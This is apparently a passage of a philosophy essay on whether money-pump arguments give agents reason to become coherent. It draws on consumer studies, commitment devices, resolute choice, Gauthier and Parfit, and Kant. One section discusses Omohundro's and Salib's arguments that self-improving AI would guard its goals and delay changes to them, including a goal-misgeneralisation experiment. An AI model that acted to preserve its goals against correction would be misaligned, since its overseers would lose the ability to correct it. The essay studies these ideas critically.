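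In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four shops in a Midwestern city, from 1991 to 1993. Of these households, 396 were inconsistent at some point. The typical inconsistency was worth about 6 percent of what a household spent on food, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month. Less educated, poorer and older households had more severe inconsistencies.

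Even this small figure may be too high. The records gave shelf prices, which can differ from what people paid, and Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that these differences alone produced the apparent inconsistencies. But their test rarely finds shoppers irrational, so it doesn't show that the households were consistent. The figure could also be too low as an estimate of everything a household overpaid, because it averages separate inconsistencies. Lanier and colleagues point out that a trader could extract more in total.

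### Consistent people and rich people

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports a much bigger number from the Netherlands, where 1,182 adults each made 25 choices over the internet. In each choice, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. The rate at which they could trade points in one account for points in the other changed from choice to choice, as prices did for the shopper.

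Choi and colleagues (2014) scored each person's consistency from 0 to 1. The shopper would score 0.8, because her two choices look consistent only if we ignore differences of up to a fifth of what she spent. The average score was 0.881. They then compared the scores with household wealth. In their main analysis of 517 households, which allowed for income, education, age and family, a person whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had 18 percent more wealth. That is nearly €17,000 for the median household, which had €93,000. Other versions of the analysis gave similar results, and the paper reports a range of 15 to 19 percent.

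If coherence brought people that much money, most egoists would have an excellent reason to acquire it. But the study only measured people's consistency and wealth; it didn't make anyone more consistent. Wealth may itself make people more consistent, since someone with savings has had more practice with investments and may be less distracted by bills. Or being careful may make people both consistent and rich. Choi and colleagues tried to address such possibilities by controlling for other factors, such as income in earlier years, and the link with wealth hardly changed. They don't claim to have controlled for everything.

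Their explanation is that consistent people have a general ability to make good decisions, which helps them in the experiment and in life. Even if that is right, coherence itself would not be the source of the money. Someone who put all her points in the first account every time, even when the second offered more, would be perfectly consistent and score 1, but nobody would expect that habit to make her rich.

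The ability also may not be general. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's spending on meat and vegetables over 24 months, and they gave the same people 22 choices much like the Dutch ones. People who were consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket than anyone else. But among another 302 customers, consistency was moderately correlated across choices about risk, sharing money and food when all three were part of an experiment.

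Supermarket purchases were more random and varied with the season, the time of day and the discounts on offer. Some of this randomness may have hidden a real connection. Consistency about risky investments could still matter for wealth, since investing is more like the experiment than buying groceries is. But the result makes it hard to tell an egoist that becoming more coherent in one part of her life would help her do better in the rest.

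### Gyms and locked savings accounts

The evidence about self-control is more direct. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went only 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit. A ten-visit pass at $10 a visit would have saved them about $600 on average over their membership. Members who paid by the month were also 17 percent more likely to stay for over a year than those who signed up for a year, even though they paid extra for the freedom to leave.

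These people would have kept $600 and gone to the gym just as often, so the loss doesn't depend on whether exercise was good for them. Some may have chosen the flat fee deliberately, because making each extra visit free might get them to go more often. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident and expected to go more often, and to cancel more promptly, than they did. In that case they lost the $600 because they predicted their own behavior wrongly. If Mara knew that she would swim only once a week, she could buy the pass and lose nothing on the fee, however weak her will.

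People who do predict their own weakness sometimes pay to guard against it, as Mara would with her vouchers. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They randomly picked 710 of 1,777 present and former clients and offered them an account that locked up their savings until the client reached a date or an amount of their choice, and 202 accepted. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all 710, including those who declined, than in the control group.

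Because the researchers chose the group at random, the offer must have caused the difference. We can't similarly conclude that consistency caused the differences in Dutch wealth. But higher savings benefit only people who wanted to save more, as the 202 who accepted presumably did. Women who showed more impatience about the present than about the future in a survey were more likely to accept, as one would expect if they wanted protection from a change in their preferences.

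A commitment can also make things worse. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2020) describes a savings plan offered to people on low incomes in the Philippines, who promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. Savings rose a good deal on average, but 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John suggests that many had set it too low. Suppose an hour in bed is worth $10 to Mara on a Monday morning. A $15 penalty for staying in bed would get her up, so she would never pay it, but if the penalty were only $5, she would stay in bed and pay. People who seemed to understand their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up for John's plan and less likely to default.

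### What it costs to become coherent

An egoist also has to consider what removing the fault would take. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each, or 3,000 in all. To see whether any two conflict, she would have to check 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days.

That wouldn't catch a cycle like Ines's, which appears only when one considers three preferences together. There are about 4.5 billion ways to pick three beliefs out of 3,000, and checking them all at the same speed would take over 400 years. Computer scientists know of no method for checking large networks of connected probabilities that is always fast, even with a computer.

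Nobody needs to check every decision for inconsistency. Ines can check her preferences among three job offers for cycles in a minute, which is worth doing with $60 at stake. But a person can find the serious inconsistencies without much effort only if she already has some idea of which decisions matter, and knowing that is a different skill from being coherent.

She might also have to give up some useful habits. Many people use rules like the one Ines uses to compare contracts, starting with one consideration and turning to the next only if the first doesn't settle the matter. Such rules can produce cycles, which a formula that gives every consideration a fixed weight would avoid. But Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 practical problems in which 90 to 97 percent of comparisons met conditions that guarantee the same answer from both methods. When people have to estimate the weights from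 a few examples, the simple rule often predicts better. If Ines switched to the formula, she would do more work to get answers that were usually the same and sometimes worse.

Arkes and colleagues also give examples in which they think coherence itself would do harm. In one, from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but not when there is only one. He breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, and to obey it he would have to be rude or go without. This example is weaker than it looks, because taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two, just as staying at home out of cowardice was different from staying at home. The guest can therefore be both coherent and polite.

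Another example is an animal that has to find food in winter without being eaten. When its energy reserves are in a certain range, the choices that give it the best chance of survival form a cycle: it should feed at B rather than A, C rather than B, and A rather than C. An animal whose choices were always transitive would be more likely to die. So cyclic choices can serve a single aim well, though it doesn't follow that the animal would give anything up to be moved round the cycle.

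### What an ordinary egoist stands to gain

Suppose Mara shops as inconsistently as a typical household in the American study, and that the whole $12.80 a month is a real loss. If she could recover it by comparing prices for an hour a month, she should do so only if she values that hour at less than $12.80. If half of the apparent loss comes from errors in the records, that limit falls to $6.40. She would have a reason to shop more consistently, as step 2 requires, but could sensibly decide not to act on it.

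She has more to gain from looking at her gym contract. Switching to a pass takes a few minutes and could save her hundreds of dollars, and the same is probably true of other subscriptions she hardly uses. If she wants to save and keeps failing, a locked account is worth trying, provided she is honest with herself about how she will behave. Nobody has shown comparable losses from cyclic preferences or incoherent credences outside the laboratory. Her best defence against bookmakers and deans may be to turn down strangers who offer her a series of trades. She can do that, and buy the pass, without changing her credences or preferences.

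## Changing one's own decision procedure

If Ines turns down everyone who offers her a series of trades, she keeps her money, but she also misses any good offer the dean might make. She has other ways to protect herself, which are easy to compare in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's 2020 money pump. There the dean makes up to three offers, and Ines pays a cent at the first to keep contract A, because she foresees that she would otherwise swap it for B.

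She could stay away from the dean. She could bind herself by leaving her contract with a lawyer who has written orders to refuse every swap. She could resolve to refuse all three offers and then refuse them. She could revise her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A.

Finally, she could replace the method she uses to compare contracts. At present she goes by title when two salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart. Suppose she instead adds a fixed amount to each salary for the title, $600 a year for associate professor and $1,300 for full professor, with nothing added for assistant professor. Then A is worth $6,300 to her, B $6,100 and C $6,000. This method can't produce a cycle, because a cycle would require a contract to be worth more than itself.

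| Response | What she ends up with | Her preferences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away from the dean | A | Still cyclic |
| Leaves the contract with a lawyer | A, less the lawyer's fee | Still cyclic |
| Resolves to refuse, and refuses | A | Still cyclic |
| Stops preferring C to A | A | No cycle among these three |
| Prices titles | A | No cycle among any contracts |

All five are better than paying the dean, provided the lawyer is cheap, but only the last two make Ines more coherent. Step 3 is therefore too strong in describing a change of decision procedure as the only way to remove her liability to lose. A habit of keeping resolutions is arguably a new decision procedure too, since it changes how her preferences lead to choices, but it doesn't change the preferences themselves.

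The lawyer and the resolution also raise a problem that the table doesn't show. If Ines can commit herself to any plan, she has to decide which contract to aim for, and whichever she picks, she prefers another. Gustafsson discusses a rule of choice that would help a little. It excludes paying a cent for A, because getting A for nothing is preferable both to that option and to everything worse than it. But the rule permits her to aim for A, B or C, so she would have to pick one arbitrarily.

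### Keeping to a plan

Avoidance and binding require Ines to spot each trap in advance and have outside help. Resolute choice requires neither, so it is the most serious alternative to becoming coherent. Its main defender, McClennen, thought that people who can carry out their plans do better than people who can only predict what they will do later.

Leo, who pays a dollar so that nobody will offer him $1 million to drop out of the final draw, illustrates the claim. At the start, he would most like to keep his dollar and go through with the draw. He would next prefer to pay the dollar, and he would least like to end up taking the million. Verbeek compares three ways of choosing in a decision tree of this shape:

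| Way of choosing | What Leo does | How he ranked this at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to refuse the million, then takes it | Last |
| Sophisticated | Pays the dollar to prevent the offer | Second |
| Resolute | Plans to refuse the million, and refuses it | First |

McClennen proposed three conditions on good planning, and Leo has to give up one of them whichever way he chooses. If he is myopic, he drops a plan he had accepted, although he has learned nothing new. If he is sophisticated, he gets a different result from the one he would have picked if he could have settled everything in a single choice. If he is resolute, he treats his options at the draw differently than he would if he were meeting them for the first time.

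The main objection to resolute choice is that it requires people to act against their preferences at the time. When the draw comes, Leo prefers the million. Gustafsson points out that a person's preferences are supposed to cover everything he cares about, including any value he places on keeping to his plans. If Leo still prefers the million after counting all of that, it would be irrational to turn it down. If preferring something means judging it better, turning it down would even be akratic, and akrasia is one of the faults that, according to step 1, we should expect to leave us worse off.

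One reply is that resolute people are better off for being resolute. By following her plan, Ines keeps A without paying the cent she would otherwise have paid. Gustafsson thinks this is a good reason to *adopt* the plan. By the third offer, however, her alternative to A is C, which she prefers to A, rather than A minus a cent.

McClennen's deeper reply, which Jaffray (2013) quotes in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, is that a resolute person achieves "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jaffray gives an example of what such cooperation could gain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in unknown proportions. A woman who dislikes unknown odds can win $100 by betting on the color of the next ball. After a coin toss, she may either bet on red with no bonus, or take a $2 bonus and bet on black after heads or yellow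 after tails. Before the toss, someone also offers her a package with a $1 bonus that commits her to black on heads and yellow on tails.

The package wins one time in three, however many of the balls are black, so she slightly prefers it to a bet on red. She also knows that after the toss she would bet on red, because by then the odds on the other color would be unknown again. So she takes the package. But if she had waited and bet on black or yellow, she would have made the same bets and been a dollar richer, whatever happened.

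Jaffray asks why the agent's later self should cooperate when it would rather bet on red. He answers that a person's successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other. This is persuasive if she cares about her whole life and expects many such choices, since keeping to her plans will benefit her overall, but it is less persuasive for the last choice in the series. Her selves must also cooperate a good deal to avoid a dominated plan. Jaffray shows that if each self merely refuses steps that belong only to dominated plans, nobody can use her as a money pump, but her choices may still form a dominated plan.

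Gustafsson considers several other possible meanings of "resolute". One is that adopting a plan changes a person's preferences. Ines would then be safe, but her need to change her preferences suggests that something was wrong with them. Another is that adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it, but people can obviously break their plans. A third is that she comes to care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational once her reasons for making the plan have gone. But the five-step argument has to take this desire as given, just as it would if she hated paying for what she could have kept.

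### A machine that repairs itself

People can change how they decide only slowly and in part. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, considers machines that could rewrite their own programs, and he argues that they would all become rational in the end, "no matter what you start with". His argument is the nearest thing in the literature to a general version of steps 1 to 4, and it runs roughly as follows:

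1. Whatever a system is trying to do, it needs space, time, matter and usable energy.
2. Some faults make it use these up with no benefit by its own standards. Omohundro calls these faults vulnerabilities.
3. A system that understands its own workings, and can alter them, has an incentive to remove any vulnerability it finds.
4. A system with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

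His examples of vulnerabilities are cyclic preferences, which could keep an agent driving in circles between three cities, and credences that expose it to a Dutch book.

Omohundro contrasts self-repair with evolution, which removes only faults that animals have actually suffered from. When he was young, a bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If such birds had evolved among cars like this, the ones that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring. A self-improving machine can look for situations that would expose a fault and correct it before they occur.

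In *The Basic AI Drives*, the text of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) adds the condition that the system will remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. This weakens the conclusion considerably, because searching all possible situations for faults could take a lot of resources, and many of the faults it found would hardly ever do harm.

The fourth step is also doubtful. Felix can't rank anchovy pizza against the others, so he doesn't maximise expected utility, but under Petersen's rule he avoids sure losses by remembering what he has passed up. A machine could do the same, or it could be resolute and stick to its earlier plans. Omohundro gives good reason to expect self-altering systems to remove faults that cause large losses, but they could stop well short of maximising expected utility.

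### Judging the change with the old procedure

Omohundro also assumes that a faulty system can recognise an improvement. Suppose Mara is about to choose between the certain $11 and the ticket, which she values at $11.40 although it can pay at most $10. Someone offers her a short course that would lower both her credences to 0.5. She knows that she would then take the $11, so by her own calculation the course would cost her 40 cents. She would pay to avoid the course, although it would leave her at least a dollar richer.

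Ines has a different difficulty. She can break her cycle by dropping any one of her three preferences:

| Preference she drops | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Each of the three cures would lead her to choose a different contract when all are available, so her preferences among the cures also form a cycle. A therapist who charged her a small fee each time she switched cures could money-pump her as the dean did.

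Both cases illustrate Velleman's point that people must already have a decision procedure in order to choose one for its results. According to Verbeek, Velleman concludes that finding the right procedure is a task for theory, like finding out a fact, and that nobody can settle it by asking which would be most beneficial. Mara can reply that she is asking only which procedure would serve her better, not which is right. But she still has to work that out using her current credences.

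She can do this if the fault lies in a part of her thinking that the task doesn't require. To see that the certain money is better, she only has to notice that $11 is more than the ticket can ever pay, and she doesn't need her credences for that. Similarly, Ines can see that A for nothing is better than A for a cent without comparing A with C. Faulty agents can therefore discover their sure losses. But to decide whether a course is worth $50, Mara has to estimate how often she will meet bookmakers, and the fault that the course would correct may also distort her estimates. An agent whose fault affects how it evaluates changes to itself could keep rejecting corrections to that fault indefinitely.

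### Keeping the old ends

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to guard their goals. If someone malicious changed a book-loving machine's goal to burning books, the machine would spend its whole future working against what it now wants. A machine that understood this would be very careful about altering itself.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the danger is serious enough to deter such a system from improving itself at all. He imagines an AI whose makers rewarded it for making paper clips, but which learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It could train a more capable version of itself using the same rewards. The new version might find that casting clips in a mold is faster, and learn to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the old version, which values bending, would consider this a disaster.

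Salib also describes an experiment in which something like this happened during ordinary training. An AI in a virtual world was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Salib infers that an AI able to see this risk would have reason to wait to improve itself until it could ensure that the improved version would share its goals. (He says that talk of an AI's reasons can be taken as a metaphor.) He also thinks the risk is much easier to see than to remove, so the wait could be long.

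Salib's argument is mainly about becoming more capable through further training, and becoming more coherent might take a much smaller change. If Ines stops preferring C to A, she can still like her subject and her colleagues as much as before. Omohundro similarly expects a system to work out its goals and write them down clearly before it changes anything else. Salib answers that today's training methods scatter an AI's goals across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

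But Omohundro's machines already have a utility function to protect, and Ines, whose preferences are cyclic, doesn't. To acquire one, she must drop a preference she now has, and afterwards she won't pursue all of her old ends. She may think this a small loss compared with being safe from exploitation by deans. The five-step argument must still include the loss, measured by her present standards, because those standards were supposed to give her a reason to change.

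### When it pays to be less rational

So far, becoming more rational has at worst taken too many resources or been too hard to judge. In some situations it would be harmful even if it took none. Parfit takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and says that he will start killing the man's children unless the man opens his safe. It would be irrational to ignore the threat. But even if the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. The robber sees that threats no longer work and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he leaves.

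While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier objected that these acts are useful, because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, the crazy acts do only harm, but taking the drug was still rational.

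This is a counterexample to step 4 if an agent's only reason to become more rational is to avoid losses. While the robber is in the house, the man would lose terribly by becoming more rational. A defender could restrict step 4 to lasting changes, and Parfit's example supports that version. Parfit says in a note that if the man had to choose one state for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold.

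In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, a billionaire shows Ruth a glass of toxin that would make her ill for a day but do no lasting damage. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, and he has a reliable way of telling whether she intends to. The rules forbid hypnosis, bets with other people and anything else that would give her an outside reason to drink.

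Ruth would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day to get the money. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so it is hard to see how she can intend to drink when she expects to have no reason to. Someone who misread the offer and thought she had to drink to be paid would easily form the intention and win the million.

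Ruth could also win by being resolute, if she really is the kind of person who drinks because she planned to. Or she could use Ainslie's idea of a private rule and promise herself to drink, so that breaking the promise would damage her trust in her own later promises. She would then have a reason to drink in the afternoon, provided she values that trust more than a day's health and expects to need it again. If this were the last decision of her life, the promise would give her no such reason.

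### A prisoner's dilemma for Ruth

The billionaire and the robber are unusual, but people often gain when others can predict what they will do. Suppose Ruth and a stranger, Owen, can each do the other a favor that costs $3 and is worth $5 to the person who receives it. They will never meet again, and each has to act before finding out what the other has done. The first number in each cell is Ruth's gain and the second is Owen's:

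| | Owen helps | Owen doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth helps | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| Ruth doesn't help | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Owen does, Ruth is $3 better off if she doesn't help, and the same is true of Owen. If both follow this reasoning, they get nothing, although they could have had $2 each.

Gauthier thought that rational people could escape the dilemma by becoming *constrained maximisers*. A constrained maximiser helps people she expects to help her in return, and no one else. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for herself at the time. People who can recognise a straightforward maximiser won't make agreements with her, even if she promises to help. Gauthier concluded that a self-interested person should become a constrained maximiser and keep her agreements even when breaking them would be better for her.

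Parfit remarked that Ruth would do better still if she merely appeared trustworthy. Gauthier's answer was that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, though not always, see what they really intend. How often matters a great deal. Suppose that everyone Ruth meets is a constrained maximiser, that each of them reads her correctly with probability p, and that those who take her for a cheat walk away. If she is trustworthy, she makes $2 whenever they read her correctly. If she is a cheat, she makes $5 whenever they misread her. Being trustworthy pays better if

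2p > 5(1 − p)

which is true when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent.

The requirement is higher if there are cheats about. Suppose half the people Ruth meets are cheats, and everyone, including her, reads others correctly with probability p. Two trustworthy people now make an agreement only if each recognises the other, which has a probability of p², and a trustworthy Ruth loses $3 whenever she misreads a cheat. Being trustworthy then pays better if

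½ × 2p² − ½ × 3(1 − p) > ½ × 5(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 83 percent. If people are harder to read than that, an egoist's best disposition is to cheat. The exact threshold depends on the size of the favors, but every version of Gauthier's argument needs a similar condition.

### Whether to act on a useful disposition

Suppose the condition holds and Ruth has become trustworthy. Owen has done his part, she will never see him again, and she can keep her $3 without anyone finding out. Gauthier claims that it is rational for her to help him, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was in the agent's interests to have. Parfit denies this. He argues that it can be in someone's interests to have a disposition, and rational for her to acquire it, even though it is irrational to act on it. The drugged man had good reason to make himself crazy, but it was still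 irrational for him to burn his manuscripts.

Parfit illustrates the point with a story about two men on a desert island. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to set it off, hoping to make the other his slave. They can read each other perfectly, so the second man makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and the first no longer has any reason to threaten him. Then the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the second man to ignore the threat and die.

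Gauthier later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replies by adding to the example that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make the man's life go better, so by the revised test he should still keep the coconut and die, minutes before he would have been free.

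Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must be useful at the time of acting. The man may then hand over the coconut, but Ruth may also cheat Owen, because her trustworthiness was useful when they made their agreement and now only costs her $3.

Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently adopt a policy and reject the acts it requires. He had in mind a leader who deters a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate. David Lewis thought forming this intention could be rational even though retaliating would not be. Parfit agrees with Lewis, because the intention protects the leader's country, while retaliating is an unwelcome side effect of having that intention.

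In an earlier form of his argument, Gauthier started from the ordinary view that people should do what is best for themselves. He argued that this view implies that people should adopt his own, since those who hold his view do better. Shelly Kagan objected that the two views are incompatible, so if the ordinary view is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary view is false, its implications don't matter. Parfit adds that a demon might reward us for believing that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, but the belief would still be false.

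Parfit's criticism weakens the five-step argument less than it weakens Gauthier's position. According to step 4, agents have reason to *become* different, and Parfit agrees that self-interest can give people reason to change their dispositions. But the useful change may be to a disposition that produces irrational acts, which is the opposite of the change described in step 4.

In 1994 Gauthier proposed a narrower test. According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, an intention is rational under this test only if the person expects that carrying it out would leave her better off than if she had never formed it. Nuclear retaliation fails the test, but drinking the toxin passes because Ruth would rather be ill for a day with $1 million than well without it. Helping Owen also passes if he has already helped her.

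The test also rules out some good gambles. Suppose Ruth can give Owen an 80 percent chance of helping first by making it certain that she will help second, whatever he does. On average this would bring her

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1

dollar. But if she is unlucky, she will have to help a man who has just let her down, and she will end up worse off than if she had never made the commitment. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier accepted that his test forbids intentions of this sort.

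MacIntosh's main objection applies to both of Gauthier's theories. MacIntosh (1991) points out in *Preference's Progress* that once Owen has acted, Ruth's disposition can no longer influence him. From then on, the most profitable disposition for her is to cheat. If it is rational to have the most profitable disposition and act on it, she should change back and cheat him. Owen can foresee this, so he won't help her. She could make her disposition irreversible, but then she would help because it forced her to, not because helping was rational.

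He proposes that Ruth change what she wants. Suppose she comes to care about keeping faith with people like Owen as much as she cares about $4. Helping him in return is now worth 2 + 4 = 6 to her, and cheating him is worth 5. She helps because she prefers to, so the objection to resolute choice doesn't apply. She also has no motive to change back after Owen has acted, because she would judge that change by her new preferences, and it would lead her to let him down. Omohundro, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, allows for something similar in his machines. They would normally protect their utility functions, but they might add a desire for revenge and let their enemies see it, as a deterrent.

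Many philosophers would call it bad faith to adopt a new aim because doing so serves the old one. MacIntosh replies that theories forbidding this are self-contradictory. A more practical worry is that people can't easily make themselves care about something, and Ruth has to care sincerely enough for Owen to see it.

If she succeeds, she no longer cares only about herself, whatever that implies about morality. But her preferences were already coherent, and the change does not make them more so. She has reason to change because wanting only her own good cost her $2 every time she met someone like Owen, and greater coherence would not have saved her that money.

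## Whether the result is a categorical imperative

Mara wants an easy life and Tomas wants to keep an animal shelter open, but the bookmaker can take $2 from either of them, and each has a reason to stop him. According to step 5, this reason is categorical because they would have it whatever they wanted. That conclusion depends on an ambiguity in the word "categorical".

Kant explained the term "categorical imperative" in his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" as an example of a hypothetical imperative, which someone who has no use for the test can ignore. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" also begins with "if", but it is categorical because the "if" describes the situation rather than what the listener wants.

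People who call a command categorical may have any of these things in mind:

- It is *universal*: it applies to every agent, whatever ends that agent has.
- It is *independent of ends*: its force doesn't come from any end.
- It is *inescapable*: it has an authority that no agent can shrug off.

A command can have some of these features without the others. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that a club's rules apply to members regardless of what they want, but may give them no reason to obey. If the club requires ties, the secretary won't withdraw the rule just because a member explains that a tie would serve none of his ends, but that member may still have no reason to wear one.

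Mara has a reason to guard against the bookmaker, but it comes from one of her ends. If she stopped minding the loss of $2, she would no longer have that reason. At best, steps 1 to 4 show that every agent has *some* end that gives it a reason to be coherent, not that an agent would still have this reason if it had no ends.

### Happiness and the counsels of prudence

Kant considered a very similar case. He thought we can safely assume that all human beings want to be happy, since this is part of their nature, so advice on how to be happy applies to everybody. He still classed such advice, which he called the counsels of prudence, as hypothetical, because it recommends an action only as a means to happiness.

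Kant also doubted that these counsels were strictly commands, because people can't say for certain what would make them happy. Riches may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be miserable. Mara's $2 is a clearer case, but by Kant's reasoning nobody could be certain that becoming coherent would make her happier on the whole.

A defender might correctly point out that step 4 is more general than Kant's counsels of prudence, because it applies to people with any end and the counsels concern only happiness. Tomas would give up his own happiness for the shelter, so a counsel of prudence might not move him, yet he still has a reason to keep his $2. But he has that reason only because the money would help the shelter, so by Kant's test it is still hypothetical.

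### People who want to lose

It is also doubtful that every agent has this reason. Ivo, who doesn't care about tomorrow, has no reason to avoid tomorrow's ruin, and the man with a robber in his house has good reason to become less rational for a while. The hardest cases are people who seem, given their ends, to have nothing to lose, and people who want to keep what they should get rid of according to step 4.

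A woman who wanted nothing could not lose anything by her own standards. But people who want nothing may be rarer than they seem. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, suggests that something is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her. A plumber's children are dear to him even while he is thinking only about a dripping tap. Someone in a very low mood may not be pleased by anything, but if picturing her children's happiness would make her less unhappy, a refined version of Fehige's account can still count their happiness as something she wants.

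A defender could say that a woman with no ends wasn't an agent, because she would never try to do anything. Step 4 would then hold, but only because "agent" would now mean someone who has ends, and the reason would still come from those ends.

Otto wants to have as little money as possible, but he can still fall victim to a Dutch book. Suppose he shares Mara's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day. If he prices bets in the standard way, he will sell both tickets at $6 each and be $2 richer whatever the weather. That is a sure loss by his standards, so he has the same reason as Mara to correct his credences.

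Otto might instead want to fail. If this were his only end, he would achieve it by failing to achieve it, so it is unclear what would count as a loss to him. But suppose he also wants a good dinner and a holiday, and wants even more to be frustrated in everything else he wants. Incoherence will then serve him well. David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that it is not contrary to reason for a man to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. On a desire-based theory of reasons, choosing ruin is a mistake if it goes against one's strongest desires, but Otto's strongest desire is for ruin.

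Greta, a poet, thinks that consistency deadens the mind. Above all, she wants her preferences to run in circles, and she tries to disrupt them whenever they settle into an order. She also doesn't want to lose money to people like the dean. She therefore has *some* reason to become coherent, which is all that step 4 claims, but a much stronger reason not to. If she cared only about being incoherent, she would have no reason to change.

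Instrumentalists can't reply that Greta's aim is irrational, because instrumentalism, as Fehige defines it, is the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. Kant's moral law would bind Greta as firmly as anyone else, whatever she wants. But an unusual enough set of ends can remove the reason in step 4, because that reason depends on what the agent wants.

### A rule that a desire could not supply

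Greta still takes the steps she thinks will keep her preferences cyclic. If she wished for cyclic preferences but did nothing to keep them, we could criticise her as we criticise Mara for staying in bed. The rule that people ought to take the means to their ends seems to apply to everyone, whatever their ends. Step 2 relies on this rule, because without it the prospect of a loss wouldn't give anyone a reason to prevent the loss. If the rule is categorical, so is one part of the five-step argument, whether or not incoherence ever costs anyone money.

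James Dreier defended a version of the rule in 1997. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, reports that Dreier called it M/E, for "means/ends". Under M/E, if you want to do one thing and believe you will do it by doing a second, you ought to do the second.

Dreier models his argument for the special status of M/E on a story by Lewis Carroll. A Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. He also accepts that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't conclude that the sides are equal to each other. Achilles offers him the extra premise that if the first two claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises for ever without success, because the Tortoise doesn't apply the rule of inference that would take him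 from the premises to the conclusion.

Imagine that Nell wants to catch the last train and believes she has to leave now, but stays in her chair. She hasn't changed her mind about the train and no other desire is holding her back. She just doesn't connect what she wants with the means of getting it. One can set out the argument like this:

1. Nell has an end and knows the means to it, but she doesn't follow M/E.
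2. If M/E got its hold on people from a desire, we could cure her by giving her the desire she lacks, which is the desire to do what M/E requires.
3. She would act on this new desire only if she took the means to satisfying it.
4. But she doesn't take the means to what she desires, so she would stay in her chair. Adding yet another desire would have the same result.
5. So M/E doesn't get its hold on people from a desire.
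6. We can't give reasons to anyone who refuses to connect means with ends, so accepting M/E is a condition of being open to reasons at all.

M/E would then apply to every agent, and its authority would not depend on any end. It would also be inescapable in a way, because anyone who rejected it would put herself beyond the reach of reasons. Dreier's own conclusion suits Hume's followers better than Kant's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". On such a view, the rule that connects desires with reasons does not itself depend on a desire, although every reason to act does.

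The argument does show that following M/E is different from having one more desire. It is more like having a capacity, and a person can have a capacity and still ask why she should exercise it. Peter Railton thought that anyone who asks "Why should I be rational?" is asking what rationality would do for her ends, and so is already committed to instrumental rationality. This seems right about Mara, who wants to know what she would gain by changing. But someone else might ask without having her own ends in mind, and want to know only whether there is any reason to be rational.

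The last step is weaker. If an engineer shows the Tortoise good evidence that a bridge is unsafe, the Tortoise may have a reason to believe it even though he won't draw the inference. Nell could likewise have a reason to leave for the station even if nobody can get her to act on it. Jollimore adds that rules of inference need premises, which logic alone doesn't provide. Someone who refuses to believe scientific evidence may be unreasonable without being illogical, and Jollimore thinks we might say the same of someone who refuses to accept moral reasons. If so, Dreier has given no ground for thinking that instrumental reasons are the only basic ones.

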